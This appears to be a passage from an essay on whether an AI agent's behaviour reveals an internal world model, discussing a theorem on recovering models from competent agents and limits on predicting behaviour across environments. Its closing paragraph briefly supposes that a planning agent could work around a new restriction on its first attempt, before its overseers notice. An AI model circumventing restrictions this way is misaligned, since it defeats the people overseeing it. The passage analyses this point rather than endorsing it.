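These objections concern single tests, which a model might pass by some shortcut. A shortcut becomes less plausible as the range of tasks grows, and *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this intuition. It proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

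The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It receives a goal made up of as many as n smaller goals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest shortfall allowed. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can estimate it with an error of no more than

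√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In this method, the agent's first action commits it to one of two goals. Suppose the ship to planet X lands there on 70% of trips, and the agent will board it 100 times. The agent can aim for at most r landings on X or for more than r. A competent agent should aim for more than 50 landings if r is 50, and for at most 90 if r is 90. The observer varies r to find the point, near 70, at which the agent switches goals. An agent without information about how often the ship lands on X could not choose correctly for every value of r.

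The guarantee is much weaker for shorter goals. For the 70% ship, if an agent has a shortfall of up to 10% on goals of length 101, its behavior lets us estimate the probability to within about 7 percentage points. With goals of length 5, the estimate could be off by 34 points, too much to be of much use.

Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be inferred from the choices of a short-sighted agent, one that only ever has to bring about an immediate result. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It would choose the same ship whether the probabilities were 70% and 30% or 90% and 10%.

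The theorem is a good answer to the claim that behavior can never reveal an internal model, but it concerns what information an agent has rather than how the agent uses it. In principle, an agent could store the best action for every goal in every state and look it up. An observer could recover a model of the environment from this enormous table, even though the agent would not work out any consequences when choosing an action. The theorem also assumes that the transitions stay the same, so it does not cover what happens when a door is suddenly locked.

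Language models have also not been shown to meet the theorem's conditions. GPT-4 often failed on routes of three or four steps in CogEval, and later reasoning models failed on problems that required a much longer search. A model can therefore perform well on many short tasks without being competent enough for the theorem to guarantee an accurate internal map. Researchers could still offer the same kind of bets to a closed commercial model, because the method requires only the model's choices.

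### Prediction and the functionalist reply

Knowing that an agent acts on a model of the world is not enough to predict its behavior in a new environment, because agents with different beliefs can behave identically until the environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent has such a model and derives limits on how precisely an observer who has seen only its behavior in one environment can predict its behavior in another.

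For example, suppose a lamp always hangs over the door that leads to the money. One agent believes that somebody hangs the lamp there to mark the right door. Another believes that the lamp's switch unlocks the chest behind whichever door the lamp hangs over. Both choose the door with the lamp every time, so no number of these trials can tell them apart. But if the experimenter moves the lamp to the other door while both agents watch, only the second agent has a reason to follow it.

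This is compatible with the theorem about competent agents, in which the observer can set the agent any goal in a large family and see how it responds in an environment that stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who has a record of behavior from one environment and has to predict what happens in a different one. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by moving the lamp. Tolman blocked paths for the same reason, instead of just watching rats run.

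A functionalist would object that we don't need to find a hidden mechanism to call an agent goal-directed. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, not because of what it is made of or how it works in detail. On this view, if a language-model agent stops working for a reward that has been spoiled, stops when its actions no longer affect whether it gets the reward, and does both across many unfamiliar tasks, it behaves in the way the term "goal-directed" was meant to describe.

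This reply is strong when the claim is that an agent is goal-directed, but weaker when the claim is that it computes its choices from a model. How an agent computes its choices matters in practice to anyone who restricts what it may do, because a planner could find a way around a new restriction on its first attempt, while an agent that depends on replay or practice would take longer, giving its overseers some time to notice.
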